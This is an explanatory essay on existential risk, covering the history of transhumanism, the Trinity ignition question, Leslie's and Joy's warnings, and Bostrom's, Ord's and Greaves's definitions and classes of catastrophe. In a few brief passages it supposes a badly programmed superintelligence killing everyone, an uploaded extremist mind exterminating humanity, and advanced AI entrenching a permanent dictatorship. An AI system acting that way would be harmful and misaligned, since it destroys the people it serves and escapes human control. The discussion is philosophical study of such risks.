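# Existential Risk, Transhumanism and Technological Optimism

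## Where the idea of existential risk came from

An existential risk is a danger that could end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroy most of its potential. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), and it has since been used to decide which dangers deserve attention first. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the transhumanist movement had started a few years earlier as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It combines the hope that people will use technology to become more than human with the fear that technology might kill everyone. Physicists were the first to take that fear seriously as a practical matter.

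### The transhumanists

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome basic biological limits, such as ageing and limited memory and intelligence. Transhumanists use the word "posthuman" for a being with capacities far greater than those of any present human. Posthumans might be our remote descendants, or people now alive who had greatly changed themselves. The word does not imply that humans have died out.

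The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, but the ideas are older. Bostrom's insider account, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), traces them to the Enlightenment and then to a 1923 essay by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who expected genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter. A year later, Bertrand Russell warned that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly make people better at harming one another.

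For decades such ideas appeared mostly in science fiction. By the 1970s and 1980s, small groups of enthusiasts also existed for life extension, space colonies or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them), but they had little to do with each other. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler gave them a common interest when he published *Engines of Creation*, a book about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things atom by atom. Drexler expected enormous benefits from the technology but also worried about the weapons it could make possible.

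Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and in the early years they had a clear libertarian flavour. The institute's email list mattered more than its conferences, because many people first came across transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s.

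Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics could respect, since some critics had found the earlier gatherings cultish. Pearce himself wanted to abolish suffering in both people and animals, with drugs and later perhaps genetic engineering. The association issued a declaration of principles and a long list of questions and answers, and it published a journal. The movement produced an unusually large amount of writing for its size, as the association had only about 3,000 members, in more than 100 countries, by 2005.

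### The bomb and the atmosphere

The fear can be traced more exactly to a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, where the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might fuse more nitrogen, and so on around the planet. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, and the two concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who would run the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the temperature and pressure would both be too low to ignite the air. But nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in Wiescher and Langanke's judgement the physicists could not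 yet call ignition impossible. They exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

The year after, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller theoretical answer. They reasoned that a fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. They also had no measurements, so they estimated the chance of fusion from the size of the nucleus and the electrical repulsion between nuclei. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction with a purpose-built accelerator and found that fusion was even less likely than the three had assumed.

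So the atmosphere could never have caught fire. Bostrom still calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, because the study of such risks relies on what philosophers call subjective probability, the degree of belief that the available evidence warrants. For example, the top card of a shuffled deck already is or is not an ace, but someone who has not seen it should put the chance of an ace at one in thirteen and bet accordingly. The probability is "subjective" because it depends on what a person is in a position to know, not because it is a matter of taste. A danger can therefore be real for the purpose of making decisions even if it later turns out to have been physically impossible.

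Whether the Trinity test was an existential risk may depend on whose evidence counts. In a 1991 interview that the science writer John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the idea that the test could ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense" and said he had been completely certain beforehand. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying. If both men were reasonable, the same explosion was an existential risk for Compton and no risk at all for Bethe. Bethe was speaking 46 years later, after the relevant measurements had been made, and the fact that those data were missing in 1945 gives some support to the more cautious reading. But even on that reading the risk was small, and it came mostly from the chance that a good physicist had made a mistake.

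Nobody can say how small the chance was. By Horgan's account, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, gives Compton's limit as three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that it is hard to see how such a number could have been calculated, since the analysis by Konopinski and colleagues contains no estimate of the probability and nothing to derive one from.

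The figure is no good as history, then, but it will do as an exercise. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose that the chance of ignition really had been three in a million, and that two billion people were alive (there were somewhat more). Then:

- everyone dies: 0.000003 × 2,000,000,000 = 6,000 deaths
- nobody dies: 0.999997 × 0 = 0 deaths

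The expected loss is 6,000 lives. This number is used to weigh a tiny chance of a vast loss against other things that might be worth doing or avoiding; ignition would not kill 6,000 people in any possible outcome of the test. At a probability of one in three million, the expected loss drops to fewer than 700 lives. Both figures count only the people alive at the time. Including the generations that would never have been born makes the expected loss far larger at the same probability.

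Two views that recur in debates about existential risk are relevant to that last step. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a chief moral priority of our time. A person can accept expected value as a guide to decisions without accepting either view. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton did not add up lives when he judged it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

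### Leslie and Joy

After 1945 the worry shifted from what a single explosion might do to the possibility of a war with thousands of warheads. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Bostrom, who repeats the remark, considers the American and Soviet arsenals a much greater existential risk than the Trinity test, because a full-scale war was quite likely and its effects might have been permanent.

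The philosopher John Leslie then treated extinction as a subject in its own right in his 1996 book, *The End of the World*. His summary, *The end is nigh* (1996), covers nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer and runaway greenhouse warming. It also covers odder cases: a physics experiment that destroys the galaxy, a "grey goo" of self-copying nanomachines, and computers that replace people, perhaps with their designers' approval. Some philosophers held that extinction would be no tragedy, because people who never come to exist have no right to be born, and Leslie counted that doctrine among the dangers.

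Leslie's first guess was a 5 per cent chance of extinction within five centuries. He raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised about a dozen years before. By Leslie's reckoning, roughly one in ten of all humans ever born is alive now. If humanity ends soon, a person living today has a fairly ordinary place in human history. If it lasts for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do. A hypothesis becomes more likely when it makes what we observe less surprising. According to the argument, the fact that we are alive now is therefore evidence for an early end.

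With Leslie's own figures (one in ten if the end is near, one in 10,000 if it is not), Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, raises the initial 5 per cent risk to about 98. Leslie stopped at 40, so he evidently gave the argument much less than its full force. The doubtful step is the assumption that you may reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the humans who will ever live. The group could instead be all primates, or everyone capable of following the argument. Bostrom, discussing a related puzzle in 2002, conceded that nobody yet had a theory of which group to use. *The End of the World*, a review of Leslie's book in the *London Review of Books*, found the book more interesting for what it reveals about our thinking on risk and probability than for anything about our eventual demise. Leslie also did not settle on one number. The book, as quoted in *Times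 Higher Education*'s review *Apocalypse sooner or later*, puts the chance of surviving the five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which would make the risk 30 per cent or more.

Bill Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had helped write an important version of the Unix operating system. He stressed that he was no Luddite. In 1998 he talked in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book in which humans gain near immortality by merging with robots. Kurzweil welcomed this prospect, but Joy felt sure that the book understated the dangers. He explained why in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an article for *Wired* magazine.

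Joy's case rests on two differences between twentieth-century weapons and twenty-first-century technologies. First, robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves, so a single release might grow without limit, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information, which for a long time kept them in the hands of states. Joy expected the newer technologies to require little beyond knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals.

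Much of this was conjecture, because the robots and nanomachines Joy had in mind did not exist in 2000. There was more evidence for the biological risks. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work in the open literature in 2001. Bostrom's paper cites the case as a sign of how hard it would be to contain such knowledge.

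### Bostrom's paper and the Oxford institute

Bostrom knew this literature and some of the people who wrote it. He presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, and he thanked Leslie and Joy in the published version. Most of the dangers he listed were already familiar. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first among the ways humanity might suddenly die out.

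Leslie had asked what might kill us all. Bostrom added a way of grouping dangers by what they would do to the whole future of intelligent life, whatever their cause. An asteroid and an engineered plague therefore fall into the same class, and so does a society that survives but can never develop any further. A world war from which humanity recovers falls outside that class, however many people it kills.

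Nick Bostrom had a practical reason for separating existential risks from other disasters. People have learned to cope with fires, epidemics and car accidents largely by trial and error, but nobody gets a second try after an existential catastrophe. The institutions and instincts people developed by surviving other disasters are therefore a poor guide to existential risks. Bostrom also complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about these risks.

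In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where staff studied both the ethics of human enhancement and large-scale risks, as well as forecasting. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its own statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. That statement gives only the institute's side, and Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-standing researchers, warns that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. Bostrom left Oxford the same year and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, founded and now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

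## What makes a risk existential

Nick Bostrom arrived at the 2002 definition by sorting risks of every size, including very ordinary ones. Bostrom described a risk by its scope (how many people it could affect), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, he divided scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal. This gives six boxes, and his own examples fill five of them:

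| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

An existential risk is therefore both global and terminal. Bostrom used "terminal" for any outcome that kills its victims or permanently prevents them from living anything like the life they hoped for. Examples include a life sentence or severe brain damage for one person, and permanent enslavement for a whole people. The definition of existential risk extends this idea to humankind and its successors, covering risks where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

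Ageing did not fit the grid. It is global and terminal, since it kills everyone who lives long enough, yet humanity survives it because people have children first. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this case led Bostrom to add generations to the scale a few years later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave scope five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity, the new name for intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are at least pan-generational and at least crushing. Bostrom wrote "at least" because he could conceive of worse disasters, which might also destroy the chance of intelligent life arising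 anywhere in the universe that events here could affect, or might leave people in a state worse than death.

Torres objected that the scale of scope confuses how many people an event affects at one time with how many it affects over the years. A heritable mutation in one person is personal by the first measure and trans-generational by the second. Torres would give space and time separate axes. That is tidier, but it hardly changes which risks are existential, since a disaster that permanently ruins life for everyone is at the extreme end of every axis in either diagram.

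The 2013 paper also changed the definition, so that a risk is existential if it threatens the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for ...". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new, and whether several of the hard cases count as existential risks depends on them.

### Who has to survive

"Earth-originating intelligent life" is deliberately broader than *Homo sapiens*. If our descendants evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, our species would have ended. Bostrom sees no need to call this a catastrophe, because what we have reason to value is not limited to one biological species. He adds that permanently ruling out such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe, which raises the separate question of whether the definition contains a posthuman ideal.

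Bostrom uses "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Torres had asked whether human extinction would count as an existential catastrophe if chimpanzees survived, since they are intelligent in some sense. Under Bostrom's definition it would, because chimpanzees show no sign of developing science.

If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years during which the Earth may stay habitable. Read literally, Bostrom's definition would count that species as Earth-originating intelligent life, so human extinction would not necessarily end such life. Bostrom still classes every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe. He argues that a replacement is far from certain to evolve and might lack the qualities we value. In *Are existential risks just about humanity*, the research group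 Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants". This wording excludes unrelated new species, as Bostrom seems to have intended.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) adds the word "sentient", arguing that human survival matters because humans are both intelligent and capable of wellbeing. She also says that where these beings live should not matter. If people moved to other planets and lived equally well there, an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. But thriving aliens with no connection to us would not make up for our extinction.

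Descendants who murder us are a harder case. Torres imagines that engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The mind multiplies, becomes far more intelligent than any human and kills everyone. Its copies then colonise space and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered, so by the 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction.

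Greaves would accept something close to that verdict. From an impartial point of view, she writes, a takeover by other beings need not be a catastrophe if they have the properties that made humans special. One could instead avoid the verdict by denying that a future of happy fanatics is "desirable", the word used in the 2013 definition. But Torres could change the example so that the copies become as admirable as the objection requires after the killing. Anyone who still thinks that the murder of all humans must be an existential catastrophe needs a definition that, unlike Bostrom's, gives special status to present people, or at least to humans.

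The word "premature" excludes extinction that comes late enough. Physicists expect the universe eventually to reach heat death, a state with no usable energy, which nobody could survive. If humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential by then, Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success. He counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

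### How long and how much

A Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for ten years would be "extremely horrible", in Bostrom's words, and might wipe out the groups it persecuted. But it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover. He says the same of a temporary global dark age.

The word "permanently" excludes any disaster from which civilisation eventually recovers. Torres objects that this leaves out disasters that cripple civilisation for millions or even billions of years. Bostrom would probably accept the exclusion for a delay of several million years, which he called "brief" in 2013 relative to the whole future. A million-year dark age would be the worst thing that had ever happened to people, yet it would not be existential if a long and good future followed. But a setback lasting billions of years could use up most of the time in which a good future was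 possible, and so destroy much of humanity's potential even though it ended.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan carries some existential risk by the standard Bostrom used in 2002, although he wrote that it is not an existential risk. His reason was that such a war would not permanently thwart humankind's potential, though it could be terminal for the cities it hit. That is a reasonable guess about how the war would go. But the same paper treats an all-out nuclear war as an existential risk so long as we cannot be sure that it would not exterminate us, and we cannot be quite sure of this about a regional war either, since it might, for example, draw in other powers. Bostrom's definition divides outcomes into those that are existential and those that are not, but a war can lead to either kind, so the question is how much existential risk it carries.

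An existential catastrophe is the event, and an existential risk is the chance of it. Writers often blur the two. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes a paper on engineered pandemics that gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic has at least some small chance of killing everyone. The phrase presumably means that one in ten thousand such pandemics would kill everyone.

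No one has set a threshold for "drastically". Greaves's example is extreme climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction more likely. Most writers would call a 95 per cent fall in that number existential, but few would say the same of a 5 per cent fall. The philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, leaves the threshold vague but requires that most of our potential is gone and very little remains. Convergence Analysis suggests calling a smaller permanent loss a "non-existential trajectory change", and warns that such a change can still be important.

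### What counts as a loss

"Potential" is the range of valuable futures still open to humanity and its descendants, and people disagree about which futures are valuable. A transhumanist may value longer lives and greater abilities. In an example from Torres, an anarcho-primitivist may think life will reach its full potential when people go back to hunting and gathering. Torres concludes that no fact could settle this disagreement and that this calls the core of the definition into question.

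Bostrom agrees with the premise, at least in part. In 2013 he described existential risk as a partly evaluative concept and compared it with democracy. We need no view about politics to tell that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but in disputed cases we may have to decide what a democracy ought to be. Similarly, people with quite different values can agree that a miserable remnant of humanity living in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology lying unused, has lost its potential. They will disagree about other futures, and in those cases calling something an existential risk means taking a side. This is a real drawback, but not a reason to abandon the concept, since many useful concepts share it.

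Extinction itself might not be bad, and Greaves lists several reasons why someone could think so. On some views, we do not wrong people by never bringing them into existence. Other views give relieving suffering so much more weight than happiness that an empty world looks better than ours. Someone could also think that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us.

Bostrom has given two answers to whether an existential catastrophe must be bad. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, we should not count a collective decision to die out as an existential disaster. This makes badness part of the concept. In 2013 he reversed this and counted every premature extinction of humanity, even one that would be benign under some theories of value. He wrote that it is "not part of the definition" that an existential catastrophe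 is bad overall, and one could even be welcome if it prevented a worse one. The later answer is more useful because a pessimist and an optimist can agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe and then argue about whether to prevent it. Under the earlier answer, they would have to settle the ethics before they could use the term.

### Global catastrophe and human extinction

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) uses "global catastrophic risk", a much broader term than "existential risk", for dangers that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. The book does not define the term precisely, but Baum's (2009) review gives its rough threshold as 10 million deaths, about one in 800 of the people alive today, or $10 trillion in damage. A bad influenza pandemic could therefore be a global catastrophe, even though humanity would almost certainly recover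 from it.

Writers usually treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides a disaster into three phases: it starts to do damage, it grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and it reaches everyone. This scheme fits plagues and wars well but fits some other existential catastrophes badly, because they might never look like disasters. Ord's example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. If our potential is far greater than anything we have achieved, that decision would destroy most of that potential without killing anyone.

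Many people use "existential risk" to mean only the risk of human extinction. Torres found this the more common usage in 2015. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, for instance, defined such a risk on its website as a threat to the existence of our species, and Bostrom's own phrasing sometimes suggests the same. The two meanings conflict if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolves into a wiser and kinder species. Our species would then be extinct, which is an existential catastrophe on the narrow definition but a success on Bostrom's. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

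The narrow meaning has since entered American law. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* (2024) that Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 and defined existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The act separately defines global catastrophic risk, which covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Under these definitions, a permanent world dictatorship that kept its subjects alive would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

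Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction makes the term easy to understand, and a scientist can use it without taking a position on what makes the future good. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, recommends studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human existence, which is easier if the definition leaves the ethics out. But extinction is often the wrong event to look at. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and makes rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano blocks out enough sunlight to ruin farming for decades and everyone starves. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the harm was done when the regime took power thousands of years earlier.

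They advise saying "extinction risk" when you mean extinction. Other catastrophes, such as collapse or a lasting dictatorship, would still need a separate definition.

### Potential or expected value

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is Bostrom's definition in fewer words. Ord does not mention extinction separately, since extinction destroys our potential, and he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents we might give rise to. He explains that losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. The definition also helps us date a catastrophe. If we set off a climate disaster that takes centuries to unfold, the existential catastrophe happens at the point of no return, even if life is still comfortable then.

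But few dictatorships are impossible to escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a second regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event we wanted to avoid. If it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent, as the definition requires. They therefore propose to count any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value as an existential catastrophe.

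Suppose that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a great future and that some event, perhaps a takeover of this kind, cuts the chance to 5 per cent. Let the great future be worth 100, and let the alternative be worth 0, no better than if everyone died painlessly today. The expected value of the future is then:

- before the event: 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 0 = 50
- after the event: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

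The event has destroyed 45 of 50 units, or 90 per cent of the expected value. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might be 90 per cent, though she thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The loss is therefore a catastrophe, or very nearly one, even by the stricter 90 per cent standard.

The answer is less clear on the potential definition. If potential means the value of the best future open to us, it was 100 before the event and is still 100, so no potential has been lost. Ord avoids this result by counting cases as existential even when "some remote chance of recovery" remains. But his definition sets no threshold for "remote", so it is unclear whether a 5 per cent chance qualifies.

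The expected-value definition also has vague edges. If the alternative to the great future is a mediocre one worth 20, expected value falls from 60 to 24. That is a loss of 60 per cent, which meets Greaves's lower threshold but not the higher one. The probabilities are the same as before, but the verdict has changed because of the value we assign to a mediocre future. Using this definition therefore requires values as well as probabilities for all the main outcomes, and people may agree that an event is terrible long before they agree on those numbers.

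In the simpler case, the future is now worth 5, and its value drops to 0 if the last way out closes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call this another existential catastrophe, since it destroys most of the value that was left, but the absolute loss is only a ninth of what the takeover caused. We therefore can't infer much from the label about how much effort it would be worth making to prevent each event.

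If humanity escapes instead, the expected value jumps from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a sudden gain an existential eucatastrophe, from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life may have been one. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", the counterpart of existential risk. A definition based on potential does not naturally account for these gains, because it compares us with the best we could have done. Under that definition, a planet where life could have arisen but did not would count as undergoing a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

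Hope and risk may not differ much in practice. Greaves considers a development that would make the future far better and is neither very likely nor very unlikely. It would be a eucatastrophe if this happened and a catastrophe if it didn't, so any effort to make it more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. Hope and risk do differ when the good outcome is already almost certain, because there is then much to lose and little to gain. They may also differ if we don't count something's failure to happen, such as people never settling in space, as an "event".

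Greaves considers the possible meanings of "potential", concludes that only expected value works, and would rather use that term openly. Potential cannot mean the value of the best possible future, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. It also cannot mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible from now on, since many of the futures people fear are bad because humanity will not act wisely. The argument is persuasive for borderline cases, but it gives less reason to drop "potential" in ordinary discussion, where most people find the word easier to understand and the definitions mostly agree.

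Expected value also depends on which kind of probability we use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, but Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports. This causes a problem when the evidence is misleading. Suppose that a dictatorship takes over and the public hopes to overthrow it soon, while only its inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value collapses, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe even though the catastrophe has already happened.

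Greaves proposes judging an event by what it would cause, rather than by what we would infer from learning of it. She takes the present probabilities and works out how they would change if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever the event would not cause. Finding out about the regime does not make it more permanent, so the discovery does not count. The takeover does count, provided we judge it by the evidence people had beforehand. Once everyone knows that the regime is permanent, the probabilities already reflect the loss, so there is no further loss to count.

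One could instead define an existential catastrophe without using expectations, by how much value an event actually destroys. Greaves considers this reasonable, but it has odd results. Someone who helps a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. If one of those people founds a permanent world tyranny a century later, helping the stranger would count as an existential catastrophe. We could also never be sure at the time whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall.

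Greaves's preferred definition requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She puts "permanent" back because of a deliberately unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, and after 2200 life goes on as before. The suffering could be great enough to cancel out the value of the entire future, so without the word "permanent" it would be an existential catastrophe. She would exclude this case to keep attention on the dangers we actually face, which lower the value of the whole future. "Permanent" then has to mean that the loss is likely to last, judged at the time of the event. If it meant that the loss did last, we would again have to wait and see whether the dictatorship fell.

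## How the future could be lost without extinction

Three of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk leave intelligent life in existence, at least for a long time. He has drawn up the classes twice. In 2002 Bostrom took two of the names from T. S. Eliot, who wrote that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper":

- bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or because someone intended it
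- crunches: human life goes on in some form but can never develop into a posthuman civilisation
- shrieks: some posthuman society comes about, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable
- whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then, slowly and irrevocably, loses nearly everything we value

In 2013 Bostrom replaced posthumanity with a different milestone, technological maturity, which he defined as near-maximal productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle other star systems with self-copying probes, redesign human biology and run minds on computers. It would count as mature even if it had done none of this, as long as it could develop the technologies quickly and easily, so a superintelligence able to invent them at short notice would already qualify.

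The later classes differ in what happens before and after that milestone:

| Class (2013) | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No, it dies out first | Bangs |
| Permanent stagnation | No, although it survives | Crunches |
| Flawed realization | Yes, but in a way that rules out most of the possible value | Shrieks, and whimpers caused by competition |
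| Subsequent ruination | Yes, with good prospects that later events ruin | Whimpers caused by hostile aliens |

The 2002 and 2013 categories do not match exactly. In the 2002 scheme, a bang had to be sudden, so a slow decline of the human population to zero had no obvious place. The 2013 definition of extinction has no such requirement.

The same cause can also lead to different classes of existential catastrophe. A world government that takes power early and halts research would cause stagnation, while one that already has mature technology but permits only a small part of the good that technology could do would cause a flawed realization. Similarly, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, since it might kill everyone (a bang) or carry out worthless goals (a shriek).

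### Survival without maturity

Permanent stagnation has three subclasses, and the simplest is unrecovered collapse. Suppose a nuclear war destroys industry everywhere and the survivors go back to farming by hand. Their descendants try to rebuild but never get back to our level, because earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that people can reach with simple tools.

It is difficult to explain why survivors of a collapse would never rebuild civilisation, given that they might have many thousands of years and some of our books. Bostrom suggests two other possible reasons. The human gene pool might degenerate, or someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, and nobody could erase that knowledge. But in *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never reverse. Past collapses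 are little guide, because they were all local and other societies carried on.

In a plateau, progress flattens far below maturity. Suppose a religious or ecological movement gains control of the whole world and bans further research. It could avoid the revolts and wars that ended earlier regimes by watching everybody and altering the brain chemistry of anyone who might rebel. Life could even be pleasant, as it is for most characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom gives as an example. Whether a pleasant plateau counts as a catastrophe is a separate question.

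Any plateau near the present level would be a sharp break with the past. Bostrom calculated in 2009 that if the economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. But this is an extrapolation, and he had noted in 2002 that progress has stalled or reversed in many places for long periods.

In the third subclass, recurrent collapse, civilisation destroys itself each time it reaches a certain level, for example because it discovers a cheap and terrible weapon. The survivors rebuild, and their descendants make the same discovery. The cause has to be strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It also has to cause a collapse every time, even though each civilisation starts from different conditions and may have learned from the ruins of the last.

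Such a pattern becomes less likely the longer it has to last. Suppose that each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, either because people finally solve the problem or because the collapse kills them all. The chance that the pattern is still going is then:

- after 10 cycles: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent
- after 50 cycles: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent
- after 100 cycles: 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003 per cent

The 10 per cent figure is invented, but any fixed chance above zero eventually gives the same result. Bostrom also applies the argument to plateaus, where it seems weaker. A regime can work to prevent its own overthrow, so the chance of overthrow might shrink each century, and if it shrinks fast enough, the plateau could last.

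Every form of stagnation leads to extinction eventually, though a great many people would live before then. Bostrom concedes that recurrent collapse would end in extinction, and a people that never leaves the Earth will die when the brightening sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

### Maturity that goes wrong

In a flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably ...". Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that only a small part of the possible value can be realised, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put things right later.

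Humanity may never put its technology to good use, an outcome Bostrom calls unconsummated realization. Suppose machines replace people first in factories, then in offices and governments, and finally altogether. They build an enormously wealthy civilisation and spread to other stars, but they have no conscious experiences, so nobody enjoys any of it. In milder versions, the machines are conscious but much less happy than they could have been, or they are happy but lack something else that matters.

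In an ephemeral realization, things go well at first and then decay because of a fault present from the start. In an appendix to the 2002 paper, Bostrom outlined one way this could happen, offering it as a suggestive story and not a proof. He noted that human evolution is slow because human generations are long. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves at will, so selection among them could be very fast.

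Selection would favour the minds that gain resources most efficiently, so minds that spend part of their income on things we value, such as art or friendship (Bostrom calls these "hobbies"), would tend to be outcompeted by those that put everything into growth. Play evolved in humans because it was useful to our ancestors, but what is useful in a digital economy may not involve anything we value, or even consciousness.

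Suppose that the hobbyists and their rivals start with equal wealth, and that the hobbyists' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and the rivals' by 2 per cent. After 500 years:

- the hobbyists' wealth has grown by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145
- the rivals' wealth has grown by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 20,000
- the hobbyists' share of the total is 145 / (145 + 20,000) ≈ 0.7 per cent

The hobbyists are far richer than when they began, but they own only a tiny share of all wealth. If property rights hold, this is only a relative loss, and Bostrom leaves open whether it would be bad enough to count as a whimper. It could be very bad, because growth has to stop once everything within reach is owned, and the hobbyists will never have more than their tiny share. If property rights fail, more efficient competitors may take even that share, causing the hobbyists to die out.

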